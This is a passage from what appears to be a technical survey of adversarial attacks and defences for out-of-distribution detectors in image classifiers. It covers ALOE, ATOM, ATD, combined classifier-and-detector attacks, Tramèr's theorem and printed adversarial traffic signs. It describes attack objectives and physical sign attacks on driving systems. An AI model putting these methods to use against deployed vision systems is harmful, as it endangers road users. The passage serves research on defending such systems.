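| Outlier exposure | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.251 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
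| Adversarial training, no outliers | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.872 | 0.667 | 0.718 | 0.413 |
| Adversarial training, unaltered outliers | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.538 |
| ALOE | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.612 |

Outlier exposure was the best of the older detectors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most one brightness step cut its AUROC from 0.985 to 0.251, so the detector rated an attacked outlier as more normal than an attacked normal image about three times in four. The AUROC of ALOE, the defence Chen and colleagues propose, fell only from 0.983 to 0.913.

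Detection held up best on the traffic signs, even though the paper opens with a stop sign. Outlier exposure kept an AUROC of 0.961 on them, but its FPR95 rose from 0.02% to 26%, so the attack substantially weakened detection at the threshold a car might use. ALOE's FPR95 stayed below 1%.

ALOE also looks less secure on CIFAR-10 when measured by FPR95 than by AUROC. Under attack, its FPR95 rose from 5% to 54%, meaning it accepted more than half of the outliers as normal. ALOE did much worse in later tests with larger attack budgets.

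The figures for ODIN and Mahalanobis may overstate their robustness. The attacks leave out the small perturbation that both detectors add to each input, as well as ODIN's rescaling of the logits. An attacker following the advice of Carlini and colleagues would include both. Chen and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and they did not use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as outlier sets for each other, so the CIFAR results provide little evidence about near-outliers.

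### Training against both attacks

ALOE stands for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure. It trains the network's parameters θ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where *U* is a large set of sample outliers, here small images from the web, and λ is one half. The left-hand term is ordinary adversarial training. The right-hand term is outlier exposure with an attacker added, who looks for the change that takes the prediction furthest from uniform.

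The left-hand term trains against attacks that aim for a wrong label, but it can also defend against inlier attacks, which aim to get a normal input rejected. The score is the largest class probability, so it is never lower than the probability of the correct class. If training keeps the correct class above 0.8 everywhere within the budget, no inlier attack within that budget can push the score below a threshold of 0.8. PGD doesn't guarantee that training achieves this, but the objective does push in that direction.

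The two variants in the table show how much each part contributes. Adversarial training without any outliers reached 0.667 on attacked CIFAR-10, compared with 0.251 for outlier exposure. Adding unaltered outliers raised it to 0.784, and attacking those outliers during training raised it to 0.913. Chen and colleagues did not include a variant that attacks only the outliers during training, so their results cannot show how a defence built for the one-sided threat model would perform.

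ALOE's results do bear on the complaint that robustness around normal inputs reduces accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ALOE's classifier was 93.9% accurate, compared with 94.1% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 the drop was larger, from 75.3% to 71.6%, and ALOE also separated unaltered outliers less well than outlier exposure did. But ALOE made the classifier much harder to fool. Under a PGD attack meant to change the predicted labels, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 84% with ALOE and 25% with ordinary training. The complaint therefore has some force, but the loss of accuracy was modest at this small perturbation budget.

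### How the two attacks combine

Chen and colleagues attacked both kinds of input in every test, so their tables do not reveal which attack did more of the damage. For a score *s*, the AUROC under a two-sided attack is

$$\Pr_{x\sim P,\;z\sim Q}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s(x')\;>\;\max_{\|z'-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s(z')\Big]$$

This threat model compares the lowest score an attacker can give each normal input with the highest score the attacker can give an outlier. Suppose a stop sign (the normal input) scores 0.94, a mailbox (the outlier) scores 0.47, and the attacker can shift any score by 0.30. If the attacker alters only the stop sign, its score falls to 0.64, which is still above the mailbox's 0.47. If the attacker alters only the mailbox, its score rises to 0.77, which is still below the stop sign's 0.94. If the attacker alters both, the mailbox scores higher than the stop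 sign, 0.77 to 0.64.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, describe attacking both normal inputs and outliers as effectively doubling the budget. One detector they tested combined an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a variant of the Mahalanobis score. Its AUROC was 0.878 without an attack, 0.602 with only normal inputs attacked, 0.606 with only outliers attacked and 0.258 with both attacked.

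The two attacks do not combine in this way in a deployed detector, which has a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the altered stop sign at 0.64 is a false alarm whether or not anybody alters the mailbox, and the altered mailbox at 0.77 is still correctly rejected. AUROC counts the pair as correct when only the stop sign is altered, even though the detector wrongly rejects the stop sign. It counts the pair as wrong when both are altered, even though the detector still rejects the mailbox. A very low two-sided AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how often either error would occur in use. The argument for taking inlier attacks seriously does not depend on that figure, because an evaluator can attack each side separately and report both results.

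### What a one-sided defence leaves open

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), from the team behind ALOE, describes a one-sided defence. It gives the classifier an extra class for outliers and rejects an input when the probability of that class is too high. In training, it attacks half of the outliers in each batch, with a budget of 8/255, and leaves the normal images unaltered. Before each pass through the data, the current network ranks 400,000 candidate outliers from hardest to easiest. For CIFAR-10, ATOM skips the hardest eighth, which may contain stray normal images, and trains on the next 100,000. The idea is that obvious outliers provide little information about where the boundary should lie.

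On CIFAR-10, with the same six outlier datasets as in the ALOE experiments, ATOM had a reported AUROC of 0.992 without an attack and 0.889 under a 40-step PGD attack on the outliers at 8/255. The AUROC of outlier exposure fell to 0.003 under the same attack. With 100 steps and five random restarts, ATOM's AUROC was still 0.838.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then attacked ATOM by altering normal inputs and, separately, outliers, using 100 steps of PGD at the same budget. They averaged the results over eight outlier datasets, some of which ATOM's designers had also used. The table compares ATOM with ATD, their own defence against both attacks.

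| Defence and normal data | No attack | Normal inputs attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD, CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 0.925 | 0.089 | 0.728 | 0.085 |
| ATD, CIFAR-100 | 0.877 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.553 |

The 0.156 is consistent with what Chen and colleagues claimed for ATOM, because they had not offered protection for normal inputs, but it shows how much a one-sided evaluation can miss. A reader who saw only the published 0.889 could easily have taken ATOM for a robust detector, yet an attacker could reverse its ranking almost completely by altering normal images.

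The 0.447 is a more direct problem, because ATOM was built to detect altered outliers and failed at that too. The different outlier datasets may explain part of the gap between 0.447 and the published figures, but probably not all of it. Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM and attacked only outliers, with a budget of 0.01, about a third of 8/255. With house numbers as the outliers for CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.241. House numbers were among the outliers in ATOM's original tests, and Meinke and colleagues report that the models ATOM's designers released did even worse. Their attacks were stronger, so the attack in ATOM's original evaluation was most likely too weak.

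ATOM was weak against both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, so the results on CIFAR-100 show the effect of training against only one kind more clearly. There, ATOM's AUROC was 0.728 when outliers were attacked, almost the same as ATD's, so its training had worked reasonably well against the attack it was meant for. When normal inputs were attacked, its AUROC was 0.089.

A toy problem in two dimensions suggests why this can happen. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained a small network to separate normal points from outliers, and varied which points they attacked during training. When they attacked the normal points, the learned boundary left a margin around them. When they attacked only the outliers, the boundary was tight around the normal points wherever there were outliers nearby. A tight boundary helps against attacks on outliers, which have to move further to cross it, but it also means a small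 change can push a normal point outside. A false-alarm penalty that covers only unaltered normal inputs does not prevent this, because those inputs are still just inside the boundary.

When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both normal inputs and outliers in the toy problem, the margin grew mainly in directions where there were no outliers. They take this as a sign that the two kinds of robustness may conflict. If a normal input and an outlier are close together, widening the margin around one narrows it around the other.

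ATD tries to manage the conflict by working on features instead of pixels. It takes an adversarially trained classifier, removes the last layer, and trains a separate network to tell normal features from outlier features. During this training, both the normal images and a set of food photographs used as sample outliers are attacked. A generator supplies further imitation outliers, which are not attacked. On CIFAR-10, ATD's AUROC was 0.837 with normal inputs attacked and 0.862 with outliers attacked. The trade-off was a lower AUROC on unaltered images (0.943, against 0.983 for ATOM). A detector can therefore be fairly well protected on both sides at 8/255, although the AUROC of 0.693 with both attacked could be much better.

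Testing attacks on only one kind of input can also hide the difference between two detectors. Stoica and colleagues compared PRO with their own detector, ROSS, which scores 25 noisy copies of an input, takes the median and adds a bonus if the scores are stable. Both detectors used the same underlying score on CIFAR-10, and the attack had a perturbation budget of 4/255. When the attack lowered the scores of normal images, each detector had an AUROC of 0.72. When it raised the scores of outliers, ROSS stayed at 0.72 but PRO fell to 0.41.

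## The view that classifier and detector must be attacked together

A self-driving car acts on a label only if the classifier produces it and the detector lets it through. The passengers are affected by the output of the whole system, so some researchers argue that an evaluation should attack both parts at once and count the wrong labels that get through. AUROC under attack cannot count these errors because it ignores the classifier's labels.

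Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make a similar case for settings without an attacker. They argue that a detector should be judged by whether it discards the classifier's wrong outputs. In their experiments, very good outlier detection could give a false impression of safety, and outlier detection performance did not show which detector was best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats the argument in a study of vision-based landing. A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one, so outlier detection is at best a rough proxy for catching its errors.

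The argument makes little difference for a mailbox, because every road-sign label is wrong for it and accepting it is always a mistake. It matters more for normal inputs. If the classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit and the detector accepts it, the detector is correct by the usual measure, since a stop sign is a normal input, but the car still drives through the junction.

### The possible outcomes

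| Input | Output of the system | What the car does | Who wants this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (stop sign) | Accepted with the right label | Stops | No attacker |
| Normal (stop sign) | Accepted with a wrong label | Drives on | Combined attacker |
| Normal (stop sign) | Rejected | Uses its fallback, if it has one | Inlier attacker |
| Outlier (mailbox) | Accepted as the class the attacker chose | What the attacker intended | Combined attacker, outlier attacker |
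| Outlier (mailbox) | Accepted as any other class | Acts on a meaningless label | Outlier attacker |
| Outlier (mailbox) | Rejected | Uses its fallback, if it has one | No attacker |

Getting an outlier accepted as a chosen class is harder than just getting it accepted, so combined attacks can have a low success rate even if the detector misses most attacked outliers.

Researchers also have to decide how heavily to penalize a classifier when an attack makes it reject a normal input. Much of the work on classifiers that can reject inputs sets this penalty at zero once the input has been altered. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that a car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign may need a human to adjust its speed. They also describe a classifier of handwritten digits trained with the method from *Confidence-Calibrated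 Adversarial Training* (2019). When rejecting perturbed digits carried no penalty, it withstood perturbations of up to 0.4 on 75.5% of digits. But perturbations of no more than 0.02 could make it reject 99.3% of digits. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues propose a penalty that is highest for an unaltered input and never rises as the perturbation grows.

### When a confident wrong label also passes the detector

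If the score is the maximum softmax probability, the attacker can pursue both goals with one objective. For a normal input *x* whose true class is *y*, it is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\neq y}\;p_k(x')$$

If a wrong class has a probability above the detector's threshold of 0.8, the classifier predicts that class and the detector accepts the image.

But the score has to fall before it rises. The stop sign from the earlier examples has logits of 4, 1 and 0 for stop, yield and speed limit, and a score of 0.936. Suppose the attack lowers the stop logit and raises the yield logit by the same amount. When both reach 2.5, the two classes tie and the score is 0.48. An attack that stops just past this point changes the label, but the detector rejects the sign. If the attack continues until the logits are 1, 4 and 0, the sign passes as "yield" with a score of 0.936. The mailbox starts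 with a score of 0.47, so an attack on it only has to raise the score.

An evaluation that stops at the first wrong label can make a confidence threshold look like a good defence. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* avoids this. It trains a classifier to have low confidence in attacked images, so its evaluation uses PGD to maximise that confidence. The attack keeps a step only if it improves the objective, and the evaluation counts errors only among the images that the threshold accepts.

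An attack can fool the classifier and still be caught by the detector, even if the detector's score comes from the classifier's own logits. Suppose an attack gives the stop sign logits of −2, 1 and −3. The classifier assigns "yield" a probability of 93.6%, but the energy score has fallen from 4.07 to 1.07, so a detector that rejects scores below 3 rejects the sign. To evade this detector, the attacker has to raise the overall level of the logits as well as change the label.

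### When the two goals compete

A detector that measures something other than the classifier's confidence needs its own term in the attack. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, extended the earlier targeted attack on outliers by Sehwag and colleagues in this way. With a high score meaning "looks normal", their attacker looks for

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big[-\log p_T(x')\;-\;\lambda\,s(x')\big]$$

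where *T* is the chosen class and *s* is the detector's score. The weight λ sets how much label probability the attacker will give up for a higher score. At zero, the attack ignores the detector. As λ grows, it turns into an ordinary outlier attack that ignores the label.

Suppose the attacker wants a mailbox accepted as a speed limit sign, the detector accepts any input that scores above 5, and the attacker can produce three altered mailboxes.

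| Altered mailbox | Probability of "speed limit" | Score | Loss at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 2 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −3.95 |
| B | 0.70 | 7 | 0.36 | −0.34 | −13.64 |
| C | 0.05 | 9 | 3.00 | 2.10 | −15.00 |

When λ is 0, the attack ends at A, which the detector rejects. When λ is 2, it ends at C, which passes the detector but gets some other label. Only the middle value leads to B, which meets both goals.

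The right weight differs from one system to the next, so an evaluator has to try several. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) is an example. Its detector combines a version of the energy score with two other signals: how close the image is to a change of label, and how much the prediction shifts when the image is flipped or cropped. Under attacks aimed only at the classifier, it had a higher average AUROC than 15 other detectors. Gursoy and Mansard then ran a combined attack, using 40 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255, on 2,000 normal ImageNet photographs for each of four networks. The table gives the percentage of images that the network mislabelled and the detector accepted, at a threshold that rejects 5% of unaltered images.

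| Network | λ = 0 (classifier only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 |

Swin-T looked the safest of the four models when the attack ignored the detector, but it was the most vulnerable when the attack targeted both. Testing only the smallest and largest weights would have put the attack's success rate against Swin-T at 21.6% instead of 99.3%. At the best weights, the attack changed the label of almost every image, so the detector was the only real obstacle. Gursoy and Mansard accept that their detector is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. Several standard detectors also accepted at least 99% of the same altered images, although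 the attack had not targeted them.

A similar trade-off appears with detectors that inspect a whole batch of images for signs of tampering. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) add a term to the attack's loss that pushes the network's internal features for altered images toward the distribution of those for natural ones. With a weight of 1 on this term, every altered CIFAR-10 image received its target label, and the detector flagged 20% of batches of 300. With a weight of 32, 97% of the images received their target label, and the detector flagged 6% of batches. With a weight of 128, the detector flagged almost no batches, but only 58% of the images received their target label.

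The attack also had to disguise the features at every layer of the network. When it disguised only the features just before the output, detectors applied to most of the earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100% of batches of 100. The same attack works on ReAct, which detects individual outliers by capping unusually large internal activations before computing an energy score. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images from CIFAR-10, ReAct missed 19% of unaltered house numbers and 95% of house numbers altered by up to 0.01. Random guessing would also miss 95%.

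Attacks on both the classifier and the detector usually add the two losses together. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) instead targets either the classifier or the detector at each step. The attack removes the part of that step that lies along the other's gradient, so that progress towards one goal does not undo progress towards the other. Against four published detectors of adversarial images, it reduced accuracy to 0% with no detections.

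### Six detectors under a combined attack

Song and colleagues used the joint loss to attack six detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, a budget of 8/255 and 100 to 1,000 steps of PGD. The detectors were ODIN, the Mahalanobis score, outlier exposure, Network Agnostophobia, an autoencoder and Deep-SVDD. Network Agnostophobia, like outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain about sample outliers. The last two detectors do not use the classifier. The autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild normal images and rejects those it rebuilds badly, while Deep-SVDD learns a sphere around the features of normal images and rejects whatever falls outside.

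The table shows their results, in per cent, with ImageNet photographs as outliers and thresholds that accept 95% of normal images. "Target" is the share of attacked outliers that the detector accepted and the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| Detector | Ordinary classifier: missed, unaltered | Missed, attacked | Target | Adversarially trained classifier: missed, unaltered | Missed, attacked | Target |
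|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 49.2 | 20.0 |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 39.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 | 88.7 | 87.1 | 46.0 | 47.9 | 41.0 |
| Autoencoder | 53.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 25.6 |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 58.6 | 96.7 | 41.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 32.5 |

With an ordinary classifier, an attacker who got a photograph accepted nearly always got the chosen label too. The other two sets of photographs gave similar results. When the outliers were handwritten digits, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time against five of the detectors and never against the autoencoder. Noise was harder to disguise. The autoencoder and the Mahalanobis detector rejected all of it, but ODIN and Deep-SVDD accepted about 99% of attacked Gaussian noise.

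Adversarial training made the combined attack much less successful, but it also damaged ordinary outlier detection. The Mahalanobis detector missed 46.0% of unaltered photographs, up from 7.3%. Song and colleagues plotted the network's last convolutional features and found that CIFAR-10 images, which had been clearly separate from the outliers, now overlapped with them considerably. A network that learns to ignore small differences may also ignore some that distinguish outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares many training methods and reports the same tendency. Larger budgets in adversarial training were associated with weaker detection of unaltered outliers.

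The size of the loss seems to depend on the budget and the method. ALOE, trained with a budget of 1/255, separated unaltered CIFAR-10 images from outliers almost as well as outlier exposure did. *HALO* has separate training terms for performance with and without an attack. Its AUROC was higher than that of the next best robust method by about 0.03 on unaltered images and 0.07 under attack.

With adversarially trained classifiers, ODIN missed fewer attacked photographs (49.2%) than unaltered ones (72.8%), so an attacker who only wanted acceptance would have done better to leave the photographs alone. The autoencoder's misses under attack fell from 82.5% to 53.5%, but it is the same detector in both halves of the table, so it cannot have become more robust. Most likely the classifier had become harder to fool, so the attack had to use more of its budget on the label and had less left for the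 detector. Because these figures measure combined attacks, they understate how many outliers a pure outlier attack could get accepted.

### What an attack on one part can miss

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested the effect of attacking only the classifier or only the detector. Their main example was OSAD (open-set adversarial defence), which combines adversarial training on normal images with training to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one. OSAD's designers had measured its outlier detection under an attack on the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that kind of attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.419 and detection AUROC was 0.813. When they attacked the detector instead, accuracy rose to 0.777 and AUROC fell to 0.544. Each attack therefore made the other part look much more robust than it was. Their own defence, ATD, showed the same pattern less strongly, with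 an AUROC of 0.918 under the attack on the classifier and 0.837 under the attack on the detector.

However, neither attack targeted the classifier and detector together. The AUROCs under the attack on the detector match those they report elsewhere for attacks on normal inputs alone, so the perturbations apparently pushed normal images towards rejection. A combined attacker would want the detector to accept those images and the classifier to mislabel them. The test is good evidence that the classifier and detector each need their own attack, but it doesn't show how often one perturbation could defeat both.

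An attack can make a classifier's confidence scores useless without changing its accuracy. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents an attack that never changes a predicted label. For each image, it takes one step that lowers the classifier's confidence if the label is right and raises it if the label is wrong. If the step would change the label, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

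They tested it on EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 77.67%. The attack left that accuracy unchanged, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack. Suppose a user keeps only the classifier's most confident answers. Before the attack, 6.9% of the kept answers were wrong, averaged over every possible cut-off. With a budget of 0.005, the attack raised this to 55.3%. A classifier of this accuracy would reach 55.8% if it were more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, so the attack had reversed the ranking almost completely.

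Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output for deciding what to reject. In one version trained on CIFAR-10, 0.67% of the accepted images had wrong labels before the attack. This rose to 7.7% when they attacked the rejection output directly and 8.3% when they attacked the softmax probability instead. At this model's acceptance rate, 8.3% means that almost every mislabelled image was accepted. The indirect attack was slightly stronger here, so it is worth trying both, although attacking the detector's own output is usually good advice.

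The attacker has to know the correct labels or use another model to guess them. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes later attacks that don't need the labels, because they either raise the confidence on every input or lower it on every input.

### Robust detection and robust classification

People often add a detector in the hope that it will catch the altered images that the classifier gets wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much this can help. Let *f* be the whole system, which outputs either a label or a rejection, written ⊥. Its robust risk at distance ε is

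$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq y\ \text{ or }\ f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\big]$$

The system must accept the unaltered input and label it correctly. For every altered version within ε, it must either label it correctly or reject it. By the theorem, anyone with such a system can construct a classifier that never rejects and whose robust risk at distance ε/2 is no higher than the system's at ε.

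Suppose the system is robust to changes of up to 8/255 on a stop sign, and an attacker alters the sign by 4/255. The new classifier works as follows.

1. It runs the system on the altered sign. If the system accepts the sign, the label must be "stop", and the classifier outputs it.
2. If the system rejects the sign, the classifier searches all images within 4/255 of the altered sign for one that the system accepts. The search cannot fail, because the original sign is in that range.
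3. It outputs the label of the image it found. That image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original sign, so its label must also be "stop".

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently.

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as L-infinity does, but the usual measure of the size of a sticker or patch does not. The proof also does not count rejecting an altered normal input as an error, a choice that Chen, Raghuram and colleagues dispute. Finally, it involves a search that nobody could carry out on a real neural network, so in principle a practical detector could still outperform every practical classifier. Tramèr argues, plausibly but without proof, that this is unlikely, because the robustness of classifiers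 seems to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the proof's construction uses no extra data.

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims about 14 detectors of adversarial images. The results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One of the 12 was the detector from Lee and colleagues' paper introducing the Mahalanobis score. Its reported results at 20/255 implied a CIFAR-10 classifier with at least 81% accuracy under attacks of 10/255, when the best available classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. A certified detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

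Tramèr's theorem covers only normal inputs, not outliers such as an altered mailbox. But the same construction works for outliers if the new system rejects an input whenever the search finds no image that the original system accepts. Suppose the original system also rejects every version of a mailbox altered by up to 8/255. If an attacker alters the mailbox by 4/255, the search finds only images that the original system rejects, so the new system correctly rejects the mailbox. It still labels a stop sign altered by 4/255 correctly. In theory, then, the construction could turn a system that never accepts an altered mailbox, or an altered stop sign under a wrong label, into one that also resists forced false alarms, but only against alterations half as large.

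## The view that outliers should not be limited to small changes

Most of the attacks described so far change each pixel value of an existing image only slightly. Some researchers accept that limit for normal inputs but see little reason for it with outliers, which do not have to resemble any original image. For example, someone who wants a car to brake at the wrong moment can choose any object, paint it in any colours and put it beside the road.

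### Where the limit comes from

Limiting attacks on normal images to small changes lets the evaluator keep using the original labels. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain that the researchers who introduced this limit, one of whom is a co-author of the paper, meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

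An evaluator needs to know much less about an altered outlier than about an altered inlier. An altered stop sign has to remain a stop sign, but an altered mailbox can become anything except a road sign that the classifier knows. The detector should still reject it if it turns into a bin, a cat or static. A perturbation budget of 8/255 around the mailbox therefore excludes nearly all the images that the detector should reject.

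### What attackers can choose

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit, and look for a real system that fits each type.

| Type of input | What the attacker has to respect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input must look exactly as it did before | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving change | A given input must keep its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
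| Non-suspicious input | The input must look real to a person | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input | The input must deliver some payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Small pixel limits most closely match attacks in which the altered image must be indistinguishable from the original, the only type of attack without a convincing example. Spammers, for instance, build their images from scratch rather than adjusting a random picture until the filter fails.

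Small limits matter partly because robustness within them often does not carry over to larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which resists changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel value. They altered only background pixels more than two pixels away from the bright strokes, but by any amount. The digits remained perfectly readable, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused a misclassification, after a median of six attempts. Raising the limit to cover such changes would not help, because a limit that large would also cover images of other digits.

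Most of these examples involve inputs that belong to one of the classifier's classes, so the argument needs some adapting for outliers. A road-sign attacker with no constraints could print a stop sign. The car would brake, and the detector would be right to accept the sign. Disguising some other object is worthwhile only if people must not see a road sign. The attacker must then submit a non-suspicious input, but the size of the change is not limited.

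### Painting freely inside a mask

Sehwag and colleagues report a targeted success rate of 95.2% for printed road signs altered without a size limit. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues describe the experiment in a short paper, *Rogue Signs* (2018), and give more of the method in a longer one, *DARTS* (2018).

The target was a system that looks for circular shapes in video, passes each one to a classifier of 43 German traffic signs, and discards answers with low confidence. The attacker therefore needed both a chosen label and acceptance. The starting image was a blank orange, white or blue disc. A mask marked out a shape on it, such as a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!", and the attacker could give the pixels inside the shape any colour. The rest of the disc stayed blank. To find the colours, Sitawarin and colleagues solved

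$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}F\big(\tau_i(x+M\cdot\delta)\big)$$

where *x* is the blank disc, δ is the change, and *M* is the mask, equal to one inside the shape and zero elsewhere. *F* is the logit loss from the earlier targeted attack. Each τ<sub>i</sub> randomly changes the brightness, viewing angle and size, so that the sign keeps working as the car approaches. The size of δ carries no penalty.

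They printed two of these signs as 30-inch posters, fixed them to a pole and drove towards them at about 10 miles an hour with a camera behind the windscreen. In 95.24% of the frames where the system detected a sign, it gave the label the attacker wanted. *DARTS* reports 96.51%. For commercial logos, which they altered under a penalty on the size of the change, the rates in the two papers were 56.60% and 52.50%.

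The evidence does not show that the missing size limit caused the gap of about 40 points. Each figure rests on two signs, which Sitawarin and colleagues chose because they had done well in simulation, and they suspect that one of the logos had a harder target. In the *Rogue Signs* test, attacks using altered real traffic signs succeeded 95.74% of the time even with the size penalty in place. In a digital test with 180 custom signs, the success rate was lower than for logos. They concluded that the mask seemed to be the stricter constraint, so an attacker who can change a few pixels completely is not necessarily stronger than one who can change all of them slightly. Against an adversarially trained classifier, custom signs were classified as their target 6.67% of the time, compared with 11.42% for logos.

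The blank disc and the mask's shape are supposed to keep the result an outlier, since a passer-by should see a heart or some graffiti rather than a road sign. Sitawarin and colleagues leave studies of what people notice to future work. One of their six masks is a circle, and a large enough circle would leave room to paint an ordinary road sign.

### Searching an image generator

Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, do without a starting image altogether. They use a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They trained one such generator on photographs of human faces and another on cartoon faces, then searched for a face that a classifier would label as, say, an airplane. If *g*(*z*) is the picture that the generator makes from the numbers *z*, and *T* is the target class, the attack on an undefended classifier looks for

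$$\min_{z}\;-\log p_T\big(g(z)\big)$$

The attack draws *z* at random, generates a face and computes the gradient of this loss with respect to *z* rather than the pixels. It then adjusts *z* and generates another face, repeating this for up to 5,000 steps or until the classifier gives the target label. An attacker without access to gradients can use a line search instead, with up to 25,000 queries.

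The attack with full access always succeeded on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers and succeeded at least 97% of the time on traffic-sign classifiers. PGD on ordinary face images, with a budget of 8/255, did almost as well, reaching 100% on CIFAR-10 and 96% to 99% on traffic signs. An attacker with full access to an undefended model therefore gained little from not being limited to small changes. The difference was much larger for attackers who could only send queries to a traffic-sign classifier. The generator search succeeded about 90% of the time, while the best of four small-change attacks succeeded at most 27% of the time.

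Hu and Pang also attacked three detectors, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images. An attack counted as successful only if the detector accepted the face and the classifier gave it the target label. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for one CIFAR-10 network.

| Detector | Human faces: full access | Human faces: queries only | Cartoon faces: full access | Cartoon faces: queries only |
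|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 96 | 45 | 87 | 59 |
| Outlier exposure | 44 | 35 | 13 | 63 |
| ATOM | 86 | 23 | 56 | 34 |

The 13% for outlier exposure understates the threat, because an attacker with full access could ignore the gradients and run the query-only attack, which succeeded 63% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. Tests on human faces support that reading, since switching to a different optimiser raised the success rate against ATOM from 86% to 99%, and against outlier exposure from 27% to 49% in a run with a different loss. The figures in the table are best read as lower bounds, and each comes from only 100 images.

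The argument for calling these images outliers is that a generator trained only on faces should produce faces, and CIFAR-10 has no class for them. Hu and Pang do not report asking people whether the final images still looked like faces.

### Searching for a detector's worst case

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, attack the detector's score and ignore the label. They object that small pixel changes rarely occur in nature and have little to do with what an image shows. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, and house numbers or celebrity faces as outliers, they searched three spaces:

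- **Position and shape.** Five numbers control how far the search rotates, shifts, resizes and slants an existing outlier.
- **Colour.** Four numbers control its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
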